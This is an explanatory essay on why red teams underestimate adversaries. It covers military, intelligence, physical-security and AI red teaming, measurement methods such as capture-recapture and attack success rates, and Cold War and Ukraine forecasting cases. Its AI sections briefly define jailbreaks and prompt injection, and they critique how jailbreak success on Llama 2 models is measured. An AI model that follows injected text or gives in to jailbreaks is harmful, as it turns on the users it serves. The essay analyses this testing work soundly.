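# Why red teams underestimate adversaries, and what corrects it

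## What red teams do and how they can underestimate an adversary

A red team is a group assigned to act or think as an adversary to test a plan, a system or a defence. Armies use red teams to play the enemy in war games, intelligence services use them to challenge their own conclusions, companies pay them to break into offices and networks, and AI developers have them try to make a model misbehave. The people whose work the red team tests are usually called the blue team. The sponsor hopes the red team will find weaknesses before a real adversary uses them.

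*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computing by having independent evaluators look for weaknesses in classified systems. Few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

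A sponsor learns more from a red team that closely matches the attackers it stands in for. "The gap" means the difference between what a red team finds or predicts and what a real adversary could do. A sponsor who takes a clean result from a weak red team as proof of safety may be worse off than one who ran no test. Sponsors have long worried about this. The Defense Science Board advises the US Secretary of Defense, and in a memorandum that opens its report *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the board's chairman described the Defense Department's record with red teams as "mixed at best".

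### The main forms of red team

Almost every organisation with a red team has its own definition of one. Mateski (2009), in *Red teaming*, compared nine definitions and found two common elements: the team looks at a problem from an adversary's or a contrarian's point of view, and does so to help someone make a decision. In *Red Team*, a book of case studies, Zenko divides the work into simulations, vulnerability probes and alternative analyses.

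An opposing force is a unit that simulates the enemy in an exercise or war game. The US Army keeps permanent ones at its training centres, and its 2007 manual calls for "a challenging, uncooperative sparring partner". The Army models its opposing force on a composite of current and projected foreign capabilities, so soldiers train against a plausible enemy that doesn't exactly match any real one. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) calls a team that adopts an adversary's viewpoint a "red cell" and reserves "red team" for a group that challenges an organisation's own plans and assumptions. The Defense Science Board uses "red team" for both, which is more common.

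In intelligence work, the red team argues against the prevailing view. The role's traditional name, devil's advocate, comes from an office that Pope Sixtus V created in the late sixteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, describes how William Colby, then director of central intelligence, tried to make such challenges part of American analysis after the agencies failed to foresee that war. His staff interviewed senior managers and found that most opposed a formal body. Some objected that an advocate known to be playing a role would drift towards extreme positions. Colby's initiative produced no decision, but Israel, also surprised by the war, did set up a unit of this kind. The CIA founded its Red Cell days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Zenko quotes the CIA's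 director as instructing it to "tell me things that others don't".

Military planning staffs have used the same form. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) recalls serving on US Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013. The team disputed assumptions in the command's plans that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban alone and that the Syrian government would soon fall. A war game would not necessarily have exposed these assumptions, because a plan can do well against a simulated enemy while resting on a false belief about an ally. Such teams have become scarce. The US Army's school for them lost its funding in 2021, and Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, found 235 red-team positions in the whole Army, including reserves, in September 2024.

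A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system or building, within an agreed scope and time. A vulnerability assessment looks for potential weaknesses. Penetration testers also learn how easy those weaknesses are to exploit, because they attack the system, according to the British government's guidance, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*. Some testers add adversary emulation, copying the known goals and methods of a particular kind of attacker. For instance, a tester emulating a gang that steals payroll data would start from the gang's usual way in and head for the payroll data. NIST, the US standards institute, includes emulation in its official definition of a cybersecurity red team, in the glossary entry *red team*.

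AI red teaming is the newest form. Majumdar and colleagues' working definition is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, typically in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. AI red teams often use two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets an AI model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make it follow the attacker instead of the user, who is usually the victim.

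AI red teamers often report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeds. If a tester tries each of fifty forbidden requests ten times and succeeds exactly once on each, the rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by test cases.

Penetration testers and AI red teamers tend to test different parts of a system. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier review of 69 papers on cybersecurity red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning or breaking into the ordinary software around the model. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do inside companies, but an attacker looking for the easiest way in has no reason to consider only the model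 or only the software around it.

### Threat models and rules of engagement

Before a test starts, someone has to choose a threat model, which is a stated assumption about who attacks, what they want, and what they know and can do. The Defense Science Board describes several threat models that the US Missile Defense Agency used for the same defence. One team consisted solely of British citizens, who learned what they could from unclassified American and foreign sources and had no contact with the system's builders. Other teams were meant to exchange detailed information with the builders continuously. The US Navy's programme for protecting its missile submarines, which began in the early 1970s, looked for any threat that physics and operational realities allowed and did not try to reproduce Soviet culture or habits.

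A careless threat model can make a result hard to interpret. Sinha and colleagues report the criticism that jailbreak research often leaves its threat model unstated and ignores easier ways to achieve the same end. A jailbreak that extracts information anyone could find with a web search is of very little use to a real attacker.

Rules of engagement are the limits a sponsor sets on what a red team may do, to whom and when. NIST (2008) describes them as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before a security test begins. They prevent accidental damage and give testers legal cover for acts that would otherwise be crimes. Sinha and colleagues point out that they also shape the findings, because they favour some methods and risks over others.

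### Five points at which an attack is lost

Even a skilled red team can underestimate an adversary. *Red Team Methodology*, from the red team at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, distinguishes two problems. A team may not know enough to model a certain adversary at all. A team that does know enough may still not use the adversary's full range of behaviour in a given test, and the sponsor would never find out without a written model of the adversary and some measure of what the team did.

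Lists of what goes wrong tend to mix causes that act at different times. The Defense Science Board's list includes a red team that mirrors its own side's culture, one with too few resources, and one that the bureaucracy has "captured". Following a single attack from the first idea to the last attempt makes it easier to see what might help. An attack open to a real adversary can drop out of a test because the red team doesn't think of it, judges it unlikely, is unwilling to pursue it, is not allowed to, or gives up too soon.

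A company might hire four testers for a month to find out whether an outsider could remove the signed contracts it keeps in a records room on the sixth floor of its head office. One attack would work, in which the outsider takes a job with the firm that cleans the building at night and carries a file out with the rubbish.

The testers may never think of the cleaners. All four testers come from network security, and they list the badge readers, the lobby, the fire doors and the wireless network. None of them has worked a night shift, and the cleaners work for another company, so they aren't on any chart the client provided. Given a second month, the testers would probably spend it on more badge readers. They need a person or a source that can supply the knowledge they lack.

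Suppose instead that one tester used to clean offices and suggests the idea. The team ranks it near the bottom of its list, reasoning that nobody would mop floors for weeks to get one file. This is mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary reasons from the same values and knowledge as oneself, which the University at Albany's glossary (2019) classes as a cognitive bias. Weeks of mopping may make sense to a thief whom a competitor has promised a large sum, even if they look absurd to a consultant who charges by the day. The client may also show optimism bias, judging bad outcomes less likely for oneself than the evidence warrants, by assuming that such thefts happen to banks and not to firms like its own. The intelligence scholar Gregory Treverton, quoted by Mateski, described the task as asking what adversaries might do "given their own goals, culture, organization", and not what we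 would do in their place. The team already has the idea, so it needs better grounds for its estimate, such as records of what thieves have actually done, rather than another brainstorming session.

A red team can rank an attack correctly and still fail to test it because the tester is reluctant to deceive people. For example, the attack might require a tester to take a job, eat with the crew and lie every night to its supervisor, who may be dismissed when the report comes out. The tester assigned to this keeps putting it off and eventually follows an employee through the lobby door instead, which feels less like a betrayal. The reluctance may be admirable, but the report still omits the attack. A more accurate estimate of the attack's likelihood would not solve this problem. The team needs a member who is prepared to carry out the attack, or a way to test the same weakness without deceiving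 the supervisor.

The rules of an exercise may prohibit an attack that a tester is willing to try. For example, if the rules of engagement cover only the client's own staff and premises, and the cleaning firm has not consented, the client's lawyers will reject a plan that involves the firm. They may have good reasons, but even a bold, well-informed red team would then have to drop the attack. Only the sponsor can address this, by bringing the cleaning firm into the agreement or at least recording that nobody tested this route. War games have the same problem. The Defense Science Board found that the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, a US exercise, left the opposing force no free play.

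Finally, suppose that the cleaning firm agrees and the tester joins the crew. On the first night the records room is locked. The tester notes that the lock held and moves on to the next item, with three weeks of the contract left. A thief would have come back, and might have discovered on the ninth night that the cleaners prop the door open while the floor dries. Teams that give up early often rely on old methods too. They try the tricks that worked at their last client's building and end the test when those fail. Security researchers call a reused attack "static" and an attack designed or tuned against the particular defence under test "adaptive". This team needs to make more attempts and change its approach after each failure. If the contract had expired after the first night, the sponsor's time limit would have been at fault.

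A reader of the final report could not tell these five cases apart, because the cleaner is missing from the report in each of them. The faults also compound. If an adversary has 100 possible attacks and each fault removes a fifth of the attacks that reach it, the number falls to 80, then 64, 51, 41 and 33. Fixing one fault completely would raise the final number only to 41.

The arithmetic is different when one fault removes far more attacks than the others. If the rules of engagement exclude nine in ten of the attacks that reach them, and the other faults still remove a fifth each, about four of 100 attacks survive. A team that thought of everything would raise that to five, while a sponsor who lifted the restrictions would raise it to 41. These figures are invented, and in practice the faults influence one another. For example, testers who know that the lawyers always rule out attacks involving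 contractors may stop thinking of such attacks.

Even when a red team does not underestimate the adversary, its sponsor can still waste the test by failing to act on the findings. Zenko recounts that before September 2001 a red team at the US Federal Aviation Administration covertly tested airport security and warned of weaknesses that terrorists could easily exploit, but that the agency's leaders ignored the warnings.

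### The proposed corrections

Three remedies come up most often. The first is to recruit offenders, such as convicted burglars or former criminal hackers, as red team members or advisers. Supporters expect offenders to know attacks that law-abiding testers would not think of, judge better which attacks are worth the trouble, and have fewer qualms about trying them.

A sponsor can also pay for success, either by promising its testers a bonus for getting in or by running a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a working attack. The money is meant to keep people trying after their first failures, and a bounty also brings in many more people than a sponsor could hire.

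Official handbooks favour structured techniques as the remedy. These are set procedures for generating or judging hypotheses. In a premortem, for example, planners imagine that their plan has already failed and write down the reasons. In devil's advocacy, one person is assigned to argue against the group. The UK Ministry of Defence defines red teaming as the independent application of such techniques, and now wants ordinary staff to use the quicker ones every day without waiting for a formal red team. The techniques mainly target biased judgement. *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming* (Kardos and Dexter, 2017), written for Australia's defence science organisation, puts the number of identified biases and mental shortcuts at more than 200.

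A fourth, newer proposal is to automate the attacker. The automated attacker may be a fixed set of scripts or, increasingly, an AI model that invents, tries and revises attacks with little human direction. Majumdar and colleagues describe a version already in use in cybersecurity, continuous automated red teaming, which checks an organisation's defences in real time, whereas a human team would check them at intervals. Automation is attractive because it makes repetition easy. A program can make thousands of attempts overnight and change each one after the last has failed.

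## Measuring the gap, and cases where the adversary was overestimated

Recommending these remedies presumes that red teams *systematically* underestimate adversaries, which is a stronger claim than that every red team occasionally misses an attack. It means that their errors are underestimates on average, so a sponsor who knows nothing else about a test should expect a real adversary to do better than the red team did. Supporting that claim requires a way to measure the gap and a fair sample of cases.

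### Four yardsticks

The most obvious way to measure the gap is to compare a red team's findings with what real attackers do later. If a burglar comes in through a door that the testers passed as secure, the testers missed something. It is much harder to tell how much they missed, because sponsors tend to repair the weaknesses that a red team reports, and later intruders mostly use the ones it didn't report. A team that found 95 of a building's 100 weaknesses and a team that found 5 could both look as though they had missed everything that mattered. Defenders also hear only about attacks that somebody notices, so a quiet year can mean that the adversary failed, lost interest or succeeded without being detected.

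A sponsor can also measure the gap by sending a stronger team against the same target, as researchers did when they re-tested 12 published defences for AI models. The stronger team misses things too, so the measured gap is a minimum unless that team has help that no real attacker would get, such as the builder's drawings. Such help can exaggerate the gap.

If no stronger team is available, the sponsor can have two independent teams test the same target and compare their findings. The sponsor can then use the overlap to estimate how much both teams missed, though the estimate depends heavily on how different the teams really are.

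Comparing forecasts with outcomes is a suitable way to test judgements about what an adversary can do or is likely to do. But many forecasts are too vague to score. Most events also happen only once, so a sensible forecast can look foolish through bad luck. A warning can also turn out wrong because it prompted the defender to prepare.

Some of these measures can reveal only underestimates. Whether or not a stronger team finds something new, the result can't show that the first team overestimated an adversary. The two-team formula never gives a total below the number of flaws already found. Forecasts can prove too high or too low, so they are the best place to look for overestimates.

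### Estimating what two teams missed

The two-team method comes from ecology, where it is called capture-recapture. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back, then checks what share of a second catch is marked. When two red teams test the same system, the first team's findings correspond to the marked fish.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws. A second team, which knows nothing of the first team's work, finds 15, and 5 of these are also on the first team's list. The first team therefore found 5 of the second team's 15, or one third. If the second team's flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws in the system, the first team found about a third of those as well. Its 20 flaws are a third of 60. In general the estimated total is

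N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws the two teams found and m is the number they share. Here N = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The two lists together contain 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 30 that nobody has found.

With counts this small, chance affects the estimate a lot. One fewer shared flaw would raise it to 75, and one more would lower it to 50. If the teams share no flaws, the formula gives no finite answer.

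A more serious problem is that two teams that never speak to each other may still overlook the same things, because they have the same training and tools. Suppose the system really has 60 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find and 40 are hard. The first team finds 80% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, or 16 + 4 = 20. The second team finds 60% of the easy flaws and 7.5% of the hard ones, or 12 + 3 = 15. Each team has found as many flaws as before, but both have mostly found easy ones. The second team will probably find about 60% of the first team's 16 easy flaws and 7.5% of its 4 hard ones, so the lists will share about 10.

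The formula now gives 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws, so the sponsor concludes that about 5 remain, when there are actually 35. The estimate is too low whenever the flaws one team finds are the ones the other team was likely to find anyway.

A flaw that neither team could ever find has no effect on the estimate. If the system had another 60 flaws like the night cleaners at the head office, which neither team would think to look for, both lists and their overlap would stay the same. The estimate can also be too high if the sponsor gives one team the network and the other the building, because their findings will hardly overlap. Professional testers with similar backgrounds are more likely to overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. Their sponsor should treat the estimate as a minimum and, if possible, choose a second team that trained somewhere else.

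The estimate also counts flaws without showing which ones a real adversary could find. Some of the missing 30 may be too hard for any attacker to find, but an attacker may need only one of the others.

### Comparing attack success rates

AI researchers often measure the gap by comparing attack success rates, such as those of two attack methods, or those of a developer's testers and outsiders. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many such comparisons don't support the conclusions people draw from them. The two rates have to estimate comparable quantities, and each estimate has to be accurate. AI researchers often make comparisons as flawed as comparing the share of patients alive two years after a new treatment with the share alive three years after an old one.

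One earlier paper compared two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2 and reported that its own method succeeded on 89% of test cases, while an established one succeeded on 31%. To test the established method, the researchers took one response to each forbidden request. To test their own, they took 392 responses and counted the request as a success if the best-scoring response succeeded. Repetition alone could produce much of the difference. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

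Chouldechova and colleagues then took 160 requests from another evaluation and gave each one to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, without any jailbreak. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that evaluation had scored 88%, although a different judge graded those answers.

The judge, usually an AI model or a simple program that decides whether an attack worked, is another source of error. Suppose exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge marks 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured success rates can still be 60% and 46%, which would lead a reader to conclude that the second system is safer. On the first system, the judge might recognise 90% of real successes but also count 30% of failures as successes, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. On the second, it might recognise 76% of real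 successes and count 16% of failures as successes, which gives 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46.

Some of the 160 "harmful" requests were also harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities. Counting answers to such requests as successful attacks makes the system look weaker and the attacker more dangerous than they are, so AI red teams can overestimate an adversary too.

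If a developer's testers try each request once and outsiders try it 392 times, the difference in their success rates mainly reflects persistence. A real attacker may well be that persistent, so the difference can be part of the gap, but it doesn't show that the outsiders had better ideas. Testing that would require giving both groups the same requests, the same number of attempts and a judge that is equally accurate for both. A single confirmed success still proves that an attack exists, whatever the rate.

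### Team B and Soviet forces

Some of the clearest evidence of underestimation comes from the Cold War. In the mid-1960s, the National Intelligence Estimates, which set out the joint judgements of US intelligence agencies, badly underrated the growth of the Soviet missile force. The 1964 estimate was that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371 by then, according to Raymond Garthoff in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack.

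By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed the estimates were still too low. George Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed in 1976 to let outside panels study the agencies' classified data and reach their own conclusions. One panel dealt with missile accuracy and another with air defences. A third, on Soviet objectives, wrote the report that Team B is remembered for.

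In that report, which the CIA has since released, Team B accused the official analysts of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders shared the American view that nuclear weapons were useful mainly for deterrence. Team B forecast that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. It also warned that within ten years the Soviet Union might expect to be strong enough to challenge vital Western interests by force.

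The Soviet Union had 235 Backfires by 1984 and, according to the CIA history, never fielded the mobile anti-missile system that Team B expected. Team B described a relentless build-up just after Soviet leaders had cut the rate of military spending, which they did not raise again for nine years. Ten years after the report, Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for radical disarmament. Team B had even found it ominous that the agencies had no intelligence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines. No evidence can count against a forecast if the lack of evidence is also treated as a sign of a threat.

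The dispute over missile accuracy took longer to settle because the evidence was in Soviet archives. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius around the target within which half the warheads land, so a smaller figure is better. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reports that in 1974 American analysts thought the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads could do no better than about 470 metres. After Team B challenged this, official estimates generally assumed about 400 metres. The Soviet figures were 650 to 700 metres, so the revision made the estimate less accurate. The Americans then estimated 220 to 280 metres for an improved generation of missiles, while Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force only barely reached the ability to destroy American missile silos that US intelligence had reported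 a decade earlier.

Historians disagree about how much of this Team B caused. Podvig treats its challenge as one of several developments that together had large consequences. Garthoff thinks it had little direct influence, and that new evidence explains the later estimates that seemed to follow Team B.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) credits the exercise's two technical panels with real give-and-take and a constructive contribution. The committee was much more critical of the panel on objectives, whose members came from one segment of opinion, and found that this had "predetermined" the outcome. It said it was not judging whose estimates were right. The archival evidence suggests that even a well-conducted exchange about missile accuracy left the estimate further from the truth.

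Team B was right that the estimates of the 1960s had been too low, but it seems to have gone wrong by correcting an error that the official analysts had already stopped making. By the mid-1970s, according to the CIA history, the official estimates generally overstated the Soviet threat, and Team B wanted to raise them further.

### Forecasts of Russia's army before February 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, most Western specialists expected a quick Russian victory. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Cohen and O'Brien (2024) reviewed 181 reports, articles and other analyses and found broad agreement that Russia could open with a devastating blow, surround or seize Kyiv within days and defeat Ukraine's regular forces within weeks. Two weeks before the invasion, the press reported that the chairman of the US Joint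 Chiefs of Staff had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall in 72 hours.

Russia's air force failed to suppress Ukraine's air defences, and its ground forces struggled to supply their advance. After a few weeks they retreated from Kyiv. Ukraine later drove them back from around Kharkiv and retook the city of Kherson. Most of the forecasters were not red teams, but they were estimating how well the enemy would fight, which an opposing force must also do before it can play its part.

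Cohen and O'Brien found that analysts wrote at length about new aircraft, missiles and doctrine but hardly mentioned the Russian forces' corruption or logistics. In a foreword to the study, the historian Hew Strachan adds that Western commentators expected Russia to begin with "shock and awe", a term from American doctrine, as the United States had in Iraq in 2003. This was mirror-imaging, and it made the adversary look stronger, though it can also make an adversary look weaker. A consultant who can't imagine mopping floors for weeks will underrate a thief patient enough to do it, and an officer from an excellent air force may credit the enemy with skills that only his own side has.

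Observers also underrated Ukraine, partly because they paid it so little attention. Some of the more optimistic commentators were soldiers who had helped train its army. Britain's trainers sent home reports, but officials filed them as records of defence cooperation, and the information never reached the people estimating how well Ukraine could fight.

In the study's closing chapters, which the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) reprinted, Cohen and O'Brien respond to three defences of the forecasts. The first is that American warnings may have let Ukraine prepare. They reply that detailed warnings came well before the invasion without changing the forecasts. The second is that a small Ukrainian force delayed the Russian capture of an airport outside Kyiv by a day, which may have prevented a dash into the capital. They reply that a Russian column in Kyiv would have faced an armed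 and hostile city. The third is that Vladimir Putin and his security service may have spoiled a sound military plan by expecting little resistance. They reply that Russia's failures of supply and tactics had little to do with Putin.

The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) responds to the study by arguing that wars are inherently hard to predict. A single war can't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, since unlikely things do happen. But forecasters who took that uncertainty seriously would have sounded less sure, and the failures were too varied to blame on a single piece of bad luck.

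The evidence that specialists overestimated Russia is strongest for the opening campaign. In *Start with the Political* (War on the Rocks, 2022), an analyst of the Russian military accepted that Russia had done much worse than most specialists expected but warned against simple conclusions about Russian military power as a whole. Strachan grants that some pre-war predictions looked better by 2024, the war's third year.

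### Which errors get studied

Both cases are unusual because somebody went back to check. The best-known failures to foresee an attack, such as the Arab-Israeli War of 1973, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, are easy to find because the defender was surprised. When a government prepares for an attack that never comes, it may conclude that its preparations worked, and often it cannot tell whether they did.

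The way cases are selected can create the appearance of a bias where none exists. Suppose governments make 100 serious underestimates of adversaries and 100 serious overestimates. If half the underestimates lead to a public inquiry but only one overestimate in twenty does, a historian who collects inquiries will find 50 underestimates and 5 overestimates. About 91% of the historian's cases will be underestimates, although governments made both errors equally often. These figures are invented, but anyone who argues from a list of famous surprises has to account for how the cases got onto the list.

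Overestimates can also go unnoticed because nobody tests them. Cohen and O'Brien describe tabletop exercises that the RAND Corporation ran in 2017 on a Russian attack on the Baltic states. In the exercises, Russia's force of about 27 battalions outmatched NATO's 12 lighter ones. Only a war there could show whether the exercises overstated Russia's strength.

Even when events show that an adversary was overestimated, officials may be slow to admit it. At a hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King reminded the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency that senators had been told to expect Kyiv to fall in three days. The director answered that the intelligence agencies had done a great job, and pointed to their correct prediction that Russia would invade. Cohen and O'Brien found few professional incentives to revisit such errors, and noted that the analysts who had been most wrong remained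 prominent.

Cohen and O'Brien (2024) argue in a magazine article, *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong*, that overestimating an adversary can do harm. Pessimism about Ukraine's chances held back military aid before the invasion and made some governments slow to send advanced weapons afterwards. In the late 1970s, fear of accurate Soviet missiles helped lead to costly new American ones.

### Where the error runs downwards

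The case that red teams underestimate adversaries is strongest when they have to find working attacks on a fixed target. A team with a one-month contract can't try everything a patient adversary could, so the attacks it demonstrates are only a minimum count of those that exist. Estimates that compare two teams' findings tend to understate how many attacks remain, because the teams share blind spots, and correcting for this would usually widen the estimated gap between red team and adversary. But a team can overestimate the adversary if it counts harmless answers as successes or relies on inside knowledge that no outsider could get.

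People have both overestimated and underestimated what adversaries have, want or will do, sometimes in the same year. In 1962 American analysts projected more Soviet intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union went on to deploy. They also unanimously concluded that Soviet leaders probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba. A general instruction to assume a more dangerous enemy would have helped with the second judgement but made the first one worse. For a penetration tester, the same instruction mostly adds a few days of work.

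## Attacks nobody on the team thinks of

Even a red team that assumes a more dangerous enemy can test only the attacks someone thinks of. The four testers hired to reach the records room list badge readers and fire doors but never consider the night cleaners. Psychologists have studied lists like theirs since the 1970s. They mostly give people a practical problem, ask for every solution or explanation they can think of, and compare the answers with a fuller list.

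### Why only a few options come to mind

In almost any situation, people consider only a few of the huge number of things they could do. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews research across the cognitive sciences and concludes that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable.

A year earlier, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2018), in *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*, had proposed a mechanism. Their example is a student choosing where to eat lunch, who thinks of two Mexican restaurants and not of catching a wild animal. In their model, people remember roughly how well each option has turned out before. They draw a few options from memory, with better odds for those that did well, and only then work out how good each one would be now. The chance that option i is the first one drawn is

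P(i) = e^(βQᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βQⱼ)

where Qᵢ is the option's past value and β is the strength of the preference for past successes. If β is zero, every option has the same chance. If β is 0.25, an option with a past value of 9 is e², or about seven times, as likely to come up as one with a past value of 1.

This saves a lot of thought when past values are a good guide to present ones. In a simulation with 1,000 options, agents who considered only ten did almost twice as well as agents who relied on past value alone, as long as past and present values were closely correlated. When the correlation was low, they did poorly.

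Phillips and colleagues also tested the idea on people. Participants learned point values for 14 ordinary words, then answered timed questions such as which word had the most vertical lines in its letters. The researchers told them that the points had nothing to do with the new questions. The 205 participants in the final analysis still chose high-point words more often than chance would explain. The effect was modest, and about half the participants showed little or no sign of it.

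If copying a badge got a professional tester into her last three clients' buildings, she will probably think of it first at the fourth. That habit is efficient when clients are all alike, but the red team is supposed to find attacks that would be useful to a thief, who has a different history and may never have copied a badge. Testers may also overlook immoral options, because people answering quickly tend to treat immoral acts as impossible.

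### How many good ideas people miss

*An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987) describes experiments on a problem that University of Oklahoma students knew well, the shortage of parking. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983), an earlier report to the US Navy, gives the results in detail. Students played representatives to the university's parking committee and wrote down every idea they had, good or bad, with no time limit. The researchers pooled the ideas, grouped minor variations together and had other people rate them. Twenty-five ideas scored above 45, on a scale where the best scored 100, and the researchers counted these as good.

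The typical student listed 11 ideas, of which only two or three were good. About two thirds of the students suggested a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was writing about at the time. Only 7% thought of the highest-rated idea, improving the existing campus transit.

In a second round of experiments, the researchers asked students how many good solutions they had failed to think of. The median answers were between 2.5 and 3. A student with two or three good ideas therefore believed they had listed about half the good ideas, when the true share was about a tenth. Students and raters may have had different standards for a good idea, but the difference is probably too large for this to explain all of it. Laziness doesn't explain it either. The researchers offered one group up to a dollar per idea, depending on quality, and another group 50 cents per idea regardless of quality,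 and neither did significantly better than students who were paid nothing extra.

Gettys thinks people misjudge how complete their lists are because they estimate what is missing by trying to think of more. The memory search that missed an idea the first time misses it again, and the person concludes that the list is nearly complete. If this is right, asking a red team whether it has thought of everything will reveal very little.

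Experience in a field does not necessarily help people think of more possibilities. Mehle (1982), in *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, gave written descriptions of faulty cars to mechanics from the university's motor pool and to students who knew something about cars. They thought aloud while listing possible causes. The mechanics listed an average of 3.36 causes per car and the students 3.43. Mehle pooled everyone's answers and removed the illogical ones, which left 17.8 causes per car, then used a mathematical model to estimate the full number at about 21.5. The average person found about 19% of the pooled causes and 16% of the estimated total.

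Both groups were also too sure that the true cause was on their own list. If all their estimates had been right, the probabilities of the pooled causes would have added up to 5.04, but they cannot exceed 1. Mehle had no way to compare the quality of the two groups' lists, so the mechanics' causes may have been better.

Another Oklahoma experiment did measure quality. Participants saw which courses a student had taken and listed the subjects the student might be majoring in. The researchers used the university's enrolment records to calculate the chance that each list contained the right subject. The chance was 48% for student participants and 51% for professional curriculum advisers. Listing every subject with at least a 2% chance would have given 91%.

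### Why an incomplete list looks complete

The client usually gives the red team a starting list of systems, entrances or known threats, and the team has to notice what the list leaves out.

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) used one for a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for causes such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a last branch for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and divided them among the branches. Other participants did the same with a tree that was missing several branches, so the causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems".

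In a made-up example, suppose the first group attributes 40 cases to the branches that the second group never sees, and 10 to "all other problems". The second group should then attribute 50 cases to "all other problems". In the experiment, people with the shortened tree gave a higher figure than the first group, but by far too little, and attributed the missing cases to the branches they could see. Experienced garage mechanics made the same mistake as students.

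A later experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, but still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. Forgetting may not be the only cause, and in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) also considered whether people are unsure what belongs under "all other problems" and whether they trust the tree because it seems credible. Testers might well trust a client's list for the same reason. If the list covers the lobby, the fire doors, the badge readers and "other", they may spend an afternoon on "other" when it needs a week.

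A single suggestion can also change what people list. Gettys describes an experiment in which people had to guess what an unknown place might be, given that visitors stayed only briefly, it had unusual smells, and it opened only during business hours. People who first heard "bakery" tended to add places like restaurants and flower shops, while those who first heard "dump" were more likely to think of chemical plants and sewage works. A common suggestion changed the lists very little, because most people were already thinking that way, but an unusual one changed them a lot. If the same holds for red teams, a leader who wants a varied list would do better to open the meeting with the strangest idea than with the most obvious one.

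### Ideas that a prompt can recover

People miss some ideas that they could have had. In one of the Oklahoma parking experiments, students worked until they said they had no more ideas. The researchers then gave some of them general hints, such as finding more parking without building more spaces, and gave others specific examples of the same strategies, such as painting the lines closer together. The researchers had sorted all the solutions into six broad categories. Students given general hints went on to find an average of 1.7 new categories, compared with 0.5 for those given specific examples, most of whom just elaborated on the examples.

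Simply returning to the problem after a week's break helped less. Students had new ideas, but most were variations on their old ones.

A general question such as "Who comes into this building but works for somebody else?" might well have led the testers at the head office to think of the cleaners. An example from another client's report, such as a thief who posed as a window cleaner, would more likely have led them to think of other disguises. But they could not have worked out from any question that the night crew props the door open while the floor dries. To learn that, they would need somebody who has worked nights, or a few evenings watching the building.

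How a team pools its ideas also matters. When people guessed a student's major, one person's list had a 34% chance of containing the right answer. The chance was 43% for four people talking together, and 54% when the researchers combined the lists of four people who had worked alone. On the parking problem, two people talking together did no better than one person alone. A red team that starts with a group discussion may therefore miss ideas that its members would have had working alone.

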